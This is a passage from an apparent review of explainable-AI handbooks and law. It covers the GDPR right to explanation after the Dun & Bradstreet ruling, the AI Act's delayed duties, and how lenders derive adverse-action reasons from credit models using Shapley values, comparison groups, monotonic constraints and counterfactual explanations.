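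Article 15 lets people ask what a company is doing with their data. For automated decisions of this kind, the company must supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The person who asks is the *data subject*, and the company that decides how and why to process the data is the *controller*.

For years legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained. The layout of the text supported those who doubted it. The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, and recitals help to interpret a law but do not create duties. Article 22 lists the other safeguards from that recital but omits this one. The phrase about the logic involved also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which govern what a company must tell people about its data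 processing in general, so it could mean a general description of the system that a company could write before making any decisions. Supporters of the right answered that people cannot contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the supporters' argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the company had reached this result. The data protection authority ordered it to tell her, but the company went to court, arguing that it could keep anything further secret to protect its business. It had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and had given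 her a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already done enough. A second court then appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see scores the same calculation had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

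Before enforcing anything, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a data subject has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. It relied mainly on the purpose of the right of access, which is to enable people to exercise their rights under Article 22. A controller must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the model is.

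Sending the applicant a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because few people could understand either. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation instead, in which the company shows how far different data would have changed the result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court summarised the standard as showing people which of their data a company used and how. The corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data were used. The press release is not binding, but its fuller version fits the Court's statement that people have a right to an explanation of the result.

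Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how the real assessment was made, including why it differed from the favourable score the company had sent to CK. It could not simply refuse on grounds of secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held that Austria could not keep a law that normally let trade secrets override the right of access.

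The ruling also binds other national courts that face the same question, but those courts still decide whether a particular explanation is good enough. It does not cover every decision that involves a model. If a loan officer reads a score and then makes a real choice, the bank can argue that the decision was not fully automated, so the specific right to an explanation does not apply.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

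The AI Act adds duties for what it calls high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a bank buys a scoring system, the seller is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions and to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. If a bank uses the system and refuses an applicant, the article doesn't entitle the applicant to anything. The bank might use the provider's documentation to explain the refusal, but clear instructions for staff could satisfy Article 13 without explaining any individual decision.

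Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the legislators concluded that keeping the old date could greatly increase the cost of complying. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists credit among the delayed uses. A scoring system already on the market by December 2027 will generally be exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030.

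Article 86, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives people affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a refused loan applicant would ask the bank, not the software company. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies when a loan officer makes the decision on the basis of a system's output. This could close the gap in the GDPR, but Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

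It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The same page gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, the general date for the Act, and the amended timetable reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list the article as an exception. An applicant could argue that the right already exists for any system whose use appears in Annex III. A bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and the omnibus postponed those rules too.

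The bank appears to have the better argument if its system is already in use. The exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act except the prohibited practices, and it applies to deployers as well as providers. Applied literally, it would free the bank from Article 86 until someone significantly redesigns the system after December 2027. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and must publish guidelines by August 2027. In the meantime, a European applicant refused by a machine has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

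None of the eight handbooks could take account of the final AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

### Testing the books' legal claims

Rothman makes the boldest claim, writing at the start of the second chapter of *Hands-On Explainable AI (XAI) with Python* that "Explainable AI (XAI) has become a legal obligation". Rothman argues that AI is a form of automatic data processing, and that rules made by the international community compel its designers to explain how they reach decisions. No international rule is that broad. Existing duties depend on the country, the kind of decision and often its consequences, and they fall mainly on the organisations that make decisions, not on software designers.

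Rothman supports the claim with three penalties from 2019. Google settled for 170 million dollars over alleged breaches of children's privacy on YouTube, and Facebook was fined 5 billion dollars over privacy. As Rothman describes them, neither case concerned a failure to explain a model's decision. The third, a French penalty of 50 million euros against Google for a lack of transparency in advertising, is more relevant because it concerned what a company tells people under the GDPR. All three show that mishandling personal data can be expensive, but none shows that designers must use explainable AI. The adverse action notice would have been a much better example, because lenders must explain individual refusals whether or not they use AI.

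In the ninth chapter, Rothman states that under the GDPR an automatic process acting on personal data must be explained, and that the "editor" of an AI system must justify its output if a plaintiff demands it. Almost every part of this needs correcting:

- Article 15 reserves the information about logic mainly for significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A program that sorts customers' addresses processes personal data automatically without making such a decision.
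- The controller owes the explanation. This may be a different company from the one that wrote the software.
- Anyone whose data the company processes can ask, without first becoming a plaintiff.
- The controller must explain the output, which is not the same as justifying it. A bank can accurately explain a refusal that was unfair.

Rothman's general prediction has proved more accurate than the details. In 2020 it was still disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, but the book presented one side as settled law. The Court of Justice has since taken largely the same side. Its ruling does not require lenders to use XAI, because a lender with a short decision tree could explain its decisions without any post hoc method.

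Manning's description of Thampi's *Interpretable AI* promises that readers will learn to "implement robust AI systems that are GDPR-compliant". The table of contents lists regulatory noncompliance as one of four gaps in the book's imaginary medical system, along with leaked data, bias and changes in the data over time. Interpretability may help to close the regulatory gap, but the GDPR also gives people rights to correct or erase their data, to object to its use and to claim compensation. An attribution method cannot provide any of these, or a member of staff who can reconsider a decision.

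The GDPR also restricts medical systems because it treats health data as especially sensitive. Article 22 prohibits significant decisions made by machine alone using such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them in the public interest. A hospital that ignored this restriction would break the law even if its system explained diagnoses well. "Useful for meeting the GDPR's transparency duties" would have been an accurate promise. The broader promise comes from the publisher's description, so it is not good evidence of what Thampi teaches.

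The H2O advertisement in Hall and Gill's report was more carefully worded, since "potentially to regulators" does not imply that any regulator has agreed to accept the result.

### Do accurate reasons have to be faithful?

None of these laws requires SHAP, a surrogate model or any other particular technique. The commentary to Regulation B comes closest to naming a method, because it describes two ways of picking reasons from a credit score, but it also allows others that give similar results. The rules differ more in what the explanation has to match.

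| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Credit applicant or customer | The principal factors that the lender considered or scored |
| FCRA | Person whose credit score counted against them | The factors that lowered the score, in order of effect |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | The bank's own validators and managers | No fixed standard |
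| GDPR, Article 15 | Data subject | The procedure and principles that the controller applied |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | The system's output, well enough to interpret and use it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

No rule in the table includes a test of faithfulness or requires a company to trace the calculations inside a neural network. But there is a good argument that American lenders owe applicants a partly faithful explanation. Suppose a late payment takes 40 points off an applicant's score and a low income takes off 15. If the bank's notice lists the applicant's postcode, which the model never used, it gives a factor the bank did not consider. If the notice lists only the low income, it gives a real factor but omits the principal one. A lender therefore has to know which features the model used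 and roughly how much each contributed to the decision. An explanation that gets either wrong is unfaithful and makes the notice inaccurate.

The CFPB's example of the refused musician shows why a plausible explanation is not enough. Most applicants would believe that "insufficient projected income" was a sensible reason for refusing a loan, but it is the wrong reason if the model used the applicant's profession. The Court of Justice took a similar position when it required Dun & Bradstreet to explain what it had actually done to produce CK's assessment. A lender that relies on a post hoc method would be wise to gather evidence that the method's explanations match how its model works, even if no regulator asks for it.

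This argument extends only to the features and their influence on the decision. A bank can send an accurate notice without knowing how a network represents a late payment internally, and it does not have to say why late payments matter. The word "principal" also implies that the factors can be ranked. They can in the example, where the model simply subtracts points. But if a late payment lowers the score by 40 points only when income is also low, the loss depends on both features, and ECOA provides no formula for dividing it between them. Bordt and colleagues' concern applies here, because a bank could divide the loss by whichever method suits it and still name factors that the model used.

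European law also limits how faithful an explanation can be. The complete algorithm would be the most faithful account of a credit score, but the Court ruled that sending it to CK would not be enough. A controller has to simplify, which means leaving out part of what the model does. The Court did not say how much a controller may omit before its account stops describing the procedure it applied.

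The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the company's explanation was true. The Court of Justice confirmed that she could inspect the personal data behind the decision, but it did not adopt the expert's proposal to show her the scores from the surrounding months. A supervisory authority can demand any information it needs from the company under Article 58 of the GDPR, while a customer who has been refused normally has to judge the explanation without seeing the model.

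## Turning a credit score into reasons for refusal

When an American lender refuses an application, it has to give the principal reasons, but its model produces only an estimate of risk. A traditional scorecard gave the applicant points for each factor, such as the length of their credit history, and added them up, so staff could easily see where the applicant had lost the most. A neural network or a set of boosted trees has no such points. Lenders can use feature attributions to reconstruct something similar, but they have to make several choices that the mathematics does not determine.

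### From score to notice

The procedure is easiest to follow with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a lender uses this one:

log-odds of default = 0.02 × card utilisation (%) + 0.8 × late payments − 0.1 × account age (years)

Card utilisation is the share of a credit limit that the applicant is using. The *odds* of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, so higher log-odds mean a riskier applicant. A real model would also have a constant to set the overall level of risk, but that constant would cancel out of the comparisons below.

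An applicant is using 80% of their limit, has made one late payment and has had the account for three years. The lender takes seven steps:

1. Score the applicant. The log-odds are 1.6 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the lender's limit.
2. Choose a comparison group. Suppose the lender chooses all applicants, who on average use 40% of their limits, have made 0.6 late payments and have had their accounts for eight years. These averages give log-odds of 0.48.
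3. Compute the attributions, which divide the gap of 1.62 among the features. In a linear model, each contribution is the weight times (applicant's value minus comparison value). Utilisation contributes 0.02 × (80 − 40) = 0.80, late payments 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, and account age −0.1 × (3 − 8) = 0.50.
4. Keep the contributions that raised the estimated risk. All three did. A 12-year-old account would have contributed −0.40, and the lender would have left it out because it counted in the applicant's favour.
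5. Rank them. Utilisation comes first, account age second and late payments third.
6. Match each one to a reason code, such as "length of credit history".
7. Send the top few.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary to Regulation B, sets no number of reasons for the last step, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also limits when a lender can rely on the procedure. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, for example, it must disclose the bankruptcy, regardless of the attributions. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns them down, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

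### Dividing a joint effect

Most models that need a post hoc explanation are not linear. When a late payment costs an applicant 40 points only if their income is also low, *Shapley values* offer a way to divide the loss between the two. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share the gains from a cooperative game among its players. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted a version called Baseline Shapley to refused applications. The contribution of feature k is:

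φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- φₖ is feature k's contribution to the gap in log-odds between the applicant and the comparison.
- n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that does not include k, and may be empty. The sign Σ adds up the results for every such set.
- |S| is the number of features in S.
- v(S) is the model's output for a hybrid record, which has the applicant's values for the features in S and the comparison values for the rest.
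- v(S ∪ {k}) is the output after feature k has also switched to the applicant's value.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1.

The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S switch before feature k. With three features, it is 1/3 when k switches first, 1/3 when k switches last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which k switches second. The second bracket measures how much the output changes when k switches after the features in S. A Shapley value is therefore the average effect of switching a feature over all possible orders.

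In the linear loan model, switching utilisation from 40 to 80 adds 0.80 whichever features have already switched. The proportions add up to 1, so the formula reduces to the weight times the difference. The order matters for the late payment and the low income. The first to switch has no effect, and the second lowers the applicant's score by 40 points. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each accounts for 20 points of the reduction.

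An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible hybrid record. Three features produce 8 of these records and 20 produce about a million, a number Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. For models made of decision trees, Hall and Gill recommend Tree SHAP because it uses the trees' structure to run much faster.

Splitting a joint effect equally between two factors can keep an important one out of the notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives the example of an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and inquiries from recent credit applications add 2.5. The equal split gives short history and high utilisation 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation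 figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had recorded utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor. The same paper concludes that Shapley rankings are justified only if the "principal" reasons are those with the largest shares of the gap, and Regulation B does not define them that way. The problem is worst for short notices, since a lender that sends four reasons would list all the factors in the example.

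### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose the lender in the loan example compares the applicant with people who only just passed. On average, these people use 30% of their credit limits, have made 0.1 late payments and have had their accounts for ten years.

| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | Contribution | Just above the pass mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (%) | 80 | 40 | 0.80 | 30 | 1.00 |
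| Late payments | 1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Account age (years) | 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Log-odds and total gap | 2.10 | 0.48 | 1.62 | −0.32 | 2.42 |

Utilisation is the first reason in both cases. For the same model and applicant, the second reason is account age when the lender compares the applicant with everyone, and the late payment when it compares the applicant with those who just passed. The difference matters to the applicant, who can dispute a wrongly recorded late payment but can only wait for an account to get older. The ranking based on those who just passed is also fragile. If their accounts were 10.3 years old on average, account age would contribute 0.73 and become the second reason again.

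The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to rank the factors behind a refusal. One finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score. The other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may use other methods that produce substantially similar results, but the commentary provides no measure of similarity. It also forbids lenders to leave out a factor that was a principal reason, although the two methods can identify different factors as principal reasons. A lender could avoid this conflict by listing every feature if the model had three, but not if it had 30.

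Because its model is linear, the loan example follows the commentary's methods exactly. The commentary refers to the average *score* on each factor, which in a linear model is the weight times the average value. If the risk a model predicts rises steeply after the first late payment and then levels off, the average of everyone's scores differs from the score of an imaginary person with 0.6 late payments. A lender with such a model should compute the scores first and then average them.

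Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly compare applicants with values at or near the best in the approved range, and suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. A lender could also use the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant, which would show the smallest change needed for approval, as a counterfactual explanation does. But the boundary is an estimate, and the lender would have to explain a different comparison to each applicant.

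*Navigating Disagreement* makes a good case for comparing a refused applicant with a profile close to the pass mark, since a refusal notice is supposed to show where the applicant fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues' own demonstration supports this. They simulated credit card customers and set the limit at a 25% risk of default. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, but the comparison profile, which used the 75th percentile of each feature, had a risk of only 1.6%. In log-odds, the applicant missed the limit by about 0.22, while the attributions divided up the 3.24 gap between the applicant and the comparison profile. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of that gap, and credit inquiries over the past year for 31%. These percentages mostly describe how the applicant differed from someone far safer than the lender required.

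Even among people who just passed, the choice of comparison has a large effect. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records so they would know each person's true risk. They trained a boosted-tree model, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. For each refusal, they computed Shapley values against 50 people from a narrow band just above the pass mark. When they picked the 50 at random, late payments were the leading reason for 57% of refused applicants. Picking the 50 whom the trees treated most like the applicant changed the leading reason for 32%. The model's errors mattered much less. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparisons, changed the leading reason for 7%.

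One of these applicants had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76. They could contribute more than the whole gap because other factors offset them, and here the applicant's use of credit slightly lowered the estimated risk. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late, but on average they used only 27% of their limits. With this group as the comparison, the contribution of late payments fell to 0.61 and that of card borrowing rose to 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant for the large change, so most applicants would see a smaller one.

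If an analyst uses SHAP without choosing a comparison group, the standard version starts from the average prediction over the data, as Nair and colleagues describe it, so the data becomes the comparison group. A lender usually knows only whether the people it approved repaid their loans, so its data may cover only approved customers. Comparing an applicant with that group matches neither method in the commentary. Approved customers can also differ substantially from applicants as a whole. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the 69% of applicants approved under an earlier lending policy had a default rate of 3.3%, compared with 8.7% for all applicants.

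### From contributions to words

According to Hall and Gill, the lender still has to match reason codes to legally acceptable reasons for refusal before the notice is finished. They expect attributions to supply the information needed for this in many cases, but call the notice a "higher bar".

Features and reason codes seldom match one to one. Another refused applicant in Nair and colleagues' demonstration had four accounts at least 30 days past due. The four largest contributions were the length of the credit history and three different measures of late payment, so a notice listing all four would have cited late payment three times. Nair and colleagues therefore combined related features and computed one contribution for each group, which also helps with correlated features. Late payments then accounted for 76% of the gap and the length of the credit history for 30%. The applicant's balances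 contributed about −6%, so a lender would leave them out.

The grouping also raised the contribution of credit history from 1.565 to 1.785, although neither the applicant's history nor the model had changed. When features interact, a group's Shapley value may not equal the sum of its members' values, and the other features' shares can change too. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that simple data preparation steps, such as transforming a continuous value or encoding a category differently, also influence the attributions. An engineer who changes how the data represents a customer's age could therefore change the explanation, deliberately or not.

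Grouping variables makes the reason for refusal harder to word. If a lender combines balance, credit limit and utilisation, a large contribution from the group does not show whether the applicant borrowed too much or had too low a limit. The difference matters because an applicant can pay off a balance but has little control over a limit. Sudjianto and Burakov's example applicant had about the same limit as similar people who had passed but owed about twice as much, which suggests that "high utilisation" would be a fair description, though the calculation alone does not establish this.

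Lenders do not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the commentary lets them write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This can mislead applicants if the model behaves unexpectedly. The same example applicant had held their oldest account for more than 24 years, yet the age of their accounts added 0.40 to the gap with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had made new accounts less risky for people with high utilisation, to test whether their methods would detect it. If a real model worked this way, "length of credit history" would accurately name the factor, but almost any applicant would think their history was too short.

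### Models built to give reasons

The handbooks address such surprises by restricting what the model can learn. A model is *monotonic* in a feature if its estimated risk never changes direction as the feature rises. Hall and Gill rate linear monotonic models as the most interpretable, because a single weight describes each feature. They give curved monotonic models a medium rating, because a feature's effect varies in size but not in direction. They give the lowest rating to models whose estimates can both rise and fall as a feature increases.

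In boosted trees, the software can enforce monotonicity as it builds each tree. Whenever a tree divides applicants by their number of late payments, the branch with more late payments must have the higher average risk. Nair and colleagues used a neural network instead. They penalised violations of monotonicity during training, checked the result, and increased the penalty until no violations remained.

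A monotonic model also gives Shapley values the expected sign. If an extra late payment never lowers the estimated risk, then changing the number of late payments from the comparison group's 0 to the applicant's 1 never lowers it, whichever other features have already been switched. The Shapley value averages these changes over all orders, so it cannot be negative. For the same reason, if estimated risk never rose with account age, a lender would never list account age as a reason for refusing someone whose account was older than the comparison group's. The constraint does not determine the size of a contribution or its rank.

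Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should obey monotonic constraints where experts expect a relationship to run in one direction. In their demonstration, constraining six of the ten features did not reduce accuracy, measured as the probability that the model would rate a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. On new customers, this probability was 0.797 for the constrained network and 0.787 for an unconstrained one. They used a single simulated dataset, and the result depends on whether the experts are right. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a monotonic model would have been wrong about some applicants because the true effect of account age reversed. A lender in that position would have to give up some accuracy to give applicants reasons they could understand.

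Nair and colleagues also object to models whose risk estimates jump. A decision tree gives everyone in the same branch the same estimate, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of a split can receive quite different ones. They believe a lender could not justify this to an applicant, and they see a conceptual problem even in models with hundreds of trees, where the jumps may be small. Hall and Gill, by contrast, advise readers to consider designing their projects around Shapley values and tree-based models. The objection to jumps has some force for a single tree but is less persuasive for a large collection of trees, because any lender with a pass mark treats two nearly identical applicants differently if one falls just short of it.

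An explainable boosting machine adds up a curve for each feature and joint effects for some pairs of features. This restricts the model's structure, but not the direction of each feature's effect. A feature's contribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the height at the comparison value. The lender can split each joint effect equally between the two features, as Shapley's formula does. The curves work much like a detailed scorecard, since anyone can see from them how the model scores every possible number of late payments. A curve can still rise in some places and fall in others, so a lender that wants the reasons to run in the expected direction has to constrain the curves too.

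Hall, Curtis and Pandey use both kinds of restriction in their credit underwriting exercise. According to the extract on O'Reilly's website, the additive models will keep "near-total explainability" as they become more complex. They then use a monotonic XGBoost model, which allows complicated interactions between features, and explain it afterwards with methods such as SHAP. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) had already combined post hoc explanations with a constrained boosted-tree model.

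Hall and Gill's example from industry is NeuroDecision, a neural network that the credit bureau Equifax constrained so that it could produce the reasons required in adverse action notices. They describe it as somewhat more accurate than conventional regression models and suggest that it could help lenders reach people with little or no credit history. The evidence for the accuracy claim is weak, because Hall and Gill give no figures and their sources are a post on Equifax's own blog and an earlier O'Reilly report that Hall co-wrote.

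### What Shapley's axioms settle

Hall and Gill tell readers to use Shapley values if they can. They call them accurate and write that their "long-standing theoretical support" might make them more suitable for regulated industries than other methods. The support comes from Shapley's proof that only one way of dividing the gains satisfies a short list of axioms. Applied to a credit score, the axioms are these:

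- The contributions add up to the whole gap between the applicant and the comparison.
- Two features that always have the same effect receive the same contribution.
- A feature that never affects the score receives nothing.
- If a score is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two.

These properties help a lender that has to defend its notices. Once it has fixed the model, the features and the comparison, it cannot increase the blame on one factor to avoid mentioning another. An examiner who repeats an exact calculation should get the same result.

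But the axioms provide no reason to prefer either comparison group in the loan example. The contributions add up to 1.62 with one group and 2.42 with the other, and each set is the only division of its gap that satisfies the axioms. Sudjianto and Burakov make the same point about the two ways of picking people who had just passed. An exact total shows that an attribution has accounted for a particular difference in scores, but not that the lender chose the right difference to explain. The axioms also do not determine which features to group together, how many reasons to send, or whether to write "utilisation" or "balance".

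Hall and Gill's claim is therefore reasonable for the third step of the procedure, but not for the whole notice. A lender could compute reasons for several comparison groups and send whichever looked best, and each version would satisfy Shapley's axioms. The lender could prevent this by choosing one group in advance, recording why, and using it for everyone. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes consistent reasons as vital for notices, fairness checks and audits. Shapley's formula can make reasons consistent only if the lender also keeps its other choices the same.

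A large contribution also does not show that a feature was worth including in the model. To measure that, Sudjianto and Burakov compare the odds of default with and without the feature, given everything else in the applicant's record. If people with otherwise identical records have a 10% risk of default, and learning about an applicant's card borrowing raises the estimate to 20%, the odds have risen by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds. In the simulation, card borrowing contributed an average of 0.42 to refused applicants' score gaps but added only 0.19 to what a lender would know from the rest of the record, since late payments and inquiries reveal some of the same financial trouble. The first number belongs in the notice because it describes how the applicant's score differed from the comparison. The second is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to remove the feature.

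### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would question why the lender needed an opaque model at all. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, and that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. Loan applications mostly consist of such data. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from understanding the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Rudin, who had also worked on financial risk assessment, had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable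 model.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a perfect explanation would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. A surrogate model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases. Even when the two agree, the surrogate may use different features. For example, it could use race to imitate a model that predicts reoffending from only age and criminal history, since the three are correlated. A lender that made the same mistake would violate Regulation B by giving a reason for refusal that its model never scored.

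Opaque models can also hide mistakes in their inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending that uses more than 130 factors. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each factor incorrectly, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. If a lender used as many factors, its refusal notice would list about four of them, and the borrower would have little chance of discovering an error among the others.

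Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) reply in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* that many explanation methods do not use surrogate models. Shapley values are computed from the trained model itself. This is a good answer to the argument about the 90% surrogate, because an exact attribution can correctly explain one applicant's score gap without reproducing the whole model, and it assigns zero to any feature the model never uses.

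The reply is less effective against Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much. A loan officer who sees a contribution of 0.72 for one late payment still can't tell how the model would treat a second. Hall and colleagues largely accept Rudin's conclusion, since they also recommend highly interpretable models for life-altering decisions. They want to combine these models with post hoc explanations, for example by training a single decision tree and then computing Shapley values for each applicant. Staff could then follow every path through the tree and see a number for each feature. NeuroDecision and monotonic boosted trees fit Rudin's position better than they might appear to, because Rudin counts models with monotonic or additive constraints as interpretable to some degree.

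A lender using an interpretable model must still choose a comparison group. The model in the loan example has three weights that anyone can read, and the applicant's second reason for refusal depends on which group the lender chooses. But an examiner who knows the weights and both groups' averages can work out both rankings of the reasons by hand and ask the lender why it chose the one it sent.

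## Explaining a model to managers, auditors and the people affected

A refusal notice gives one applicant a short list of reason codes. The lender also has to explain the same model to the engineers who maintain it, the managers who approve it and the auditors who check it, and they would learn little from that list.

Munn and Pitman's categories of practitioners, observers and end users cover managers, auditors and the people a model affects. Observers neither build the model nor work with its predictions, but use explanations to check that it performs as it should. End users are the most mixed group. A loan officer may know more about lending than the engineers do, while the applicant may know little about lending or machine learning.

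O'Reilly's *Interacting with Explainable AI*, a chapter from Munn and Pitman's handbook, compares an unexplained model to a coworker who takes a task into another room, comes back with the answer and leaves without responding to questions. Munn and Pitman want explanation to start a dialogue between the model and its users, though they concede that the dialogue is still very limited. A reader puzzled by an attribution chart can't ask it a follow-up question, as they could with a real coworker.

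### What each audience receives

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. One company that helped banks explain their credit risk models had several uses for the same Shapley values. Risk analysts used them before a launch to check whether the model relied on the features a person would. Loan officers and other decision-makers could consult them, and customer support staff could use them to explain a decision to a customer, for example by saying that 55% of it came from the customer's age.

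That answer wouldn't help a customer much, because nobody can change their age, and 55% means nothing to someone who doesn't know which comparison group the bank chose. The company hoped to show attributions directly to customers one day but had not started.

Auditors need *model documentation*, a written record of how a team built and tested a model, including its training procedure and data. In the financial companies that Bhatt and colleagues describe, every model had to pass an internal audit by risk and legal teams. The auditors examined whether each model's design was sound, how its predictions compared with what later happened, and how the company would monitor it. Data scientists hoped that explanations would help show that the design was sound. They also wanted to change the inputs slightly and watch the output, because an unexpectedly large jump can mean the model is unstable.

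Feature attribution leaves out much of what people want to know about a system. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 71 people who develop or use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Just over half mentioned the developers' design decisions, and 22% mentioned the model's limits. Only 20% mentioned explanations that relate an output to the input, as feature attribution does. A company's lawyers, for example, might need to ask how a supplier collected its training data, which feature attribution does not show.

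Some audiences want less detail. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), industrial experts skipped the attributions and looked for the recommendation. They preferred rounded figures ("165 bar" to "166.8 bar"), and raw SHAP values did not help those unfamiliar with the method. The developers removed the SHAP values and put a one-sentence summary at the top. This made the explanation easier to use but harder to check, because experts who doubt the summary can no longer see the values behind it.

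Others do not always want an explanation. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed experienced professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. They needed access to engineers and vendors they trusted, and wanted to know how a system fails as much as how it works. Some also had to explain the system to somebody else, as a manager does when presenting a model to the board. A chart that satisfies the manager may not be enough to answer the board's questions.

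### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

For the person affected, handbooks often recommend a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest feasible change that would alter the decision. Bhatt and colleagues express the basic search as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the applicant's record, c is an altered record, f is the model's decision, and d measures the distance between the two records. The analyst imposes feasibility as an extra condition by restricting the changes the search may consider.

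The loan model used earlier gave an applicant log-odds of 2.1. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 1.5. The applicant could reach that threshold by reducing card utilisation from 80% to 50%, since 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. Letting the account age six more years would have the same effect. Removing the late payment would lower the log-odds by 0.8, but the applicant can't undo a payment that really was late. The lender would therefore probably write, "If you had been using 50% of your credit limit, we would have approved your application."

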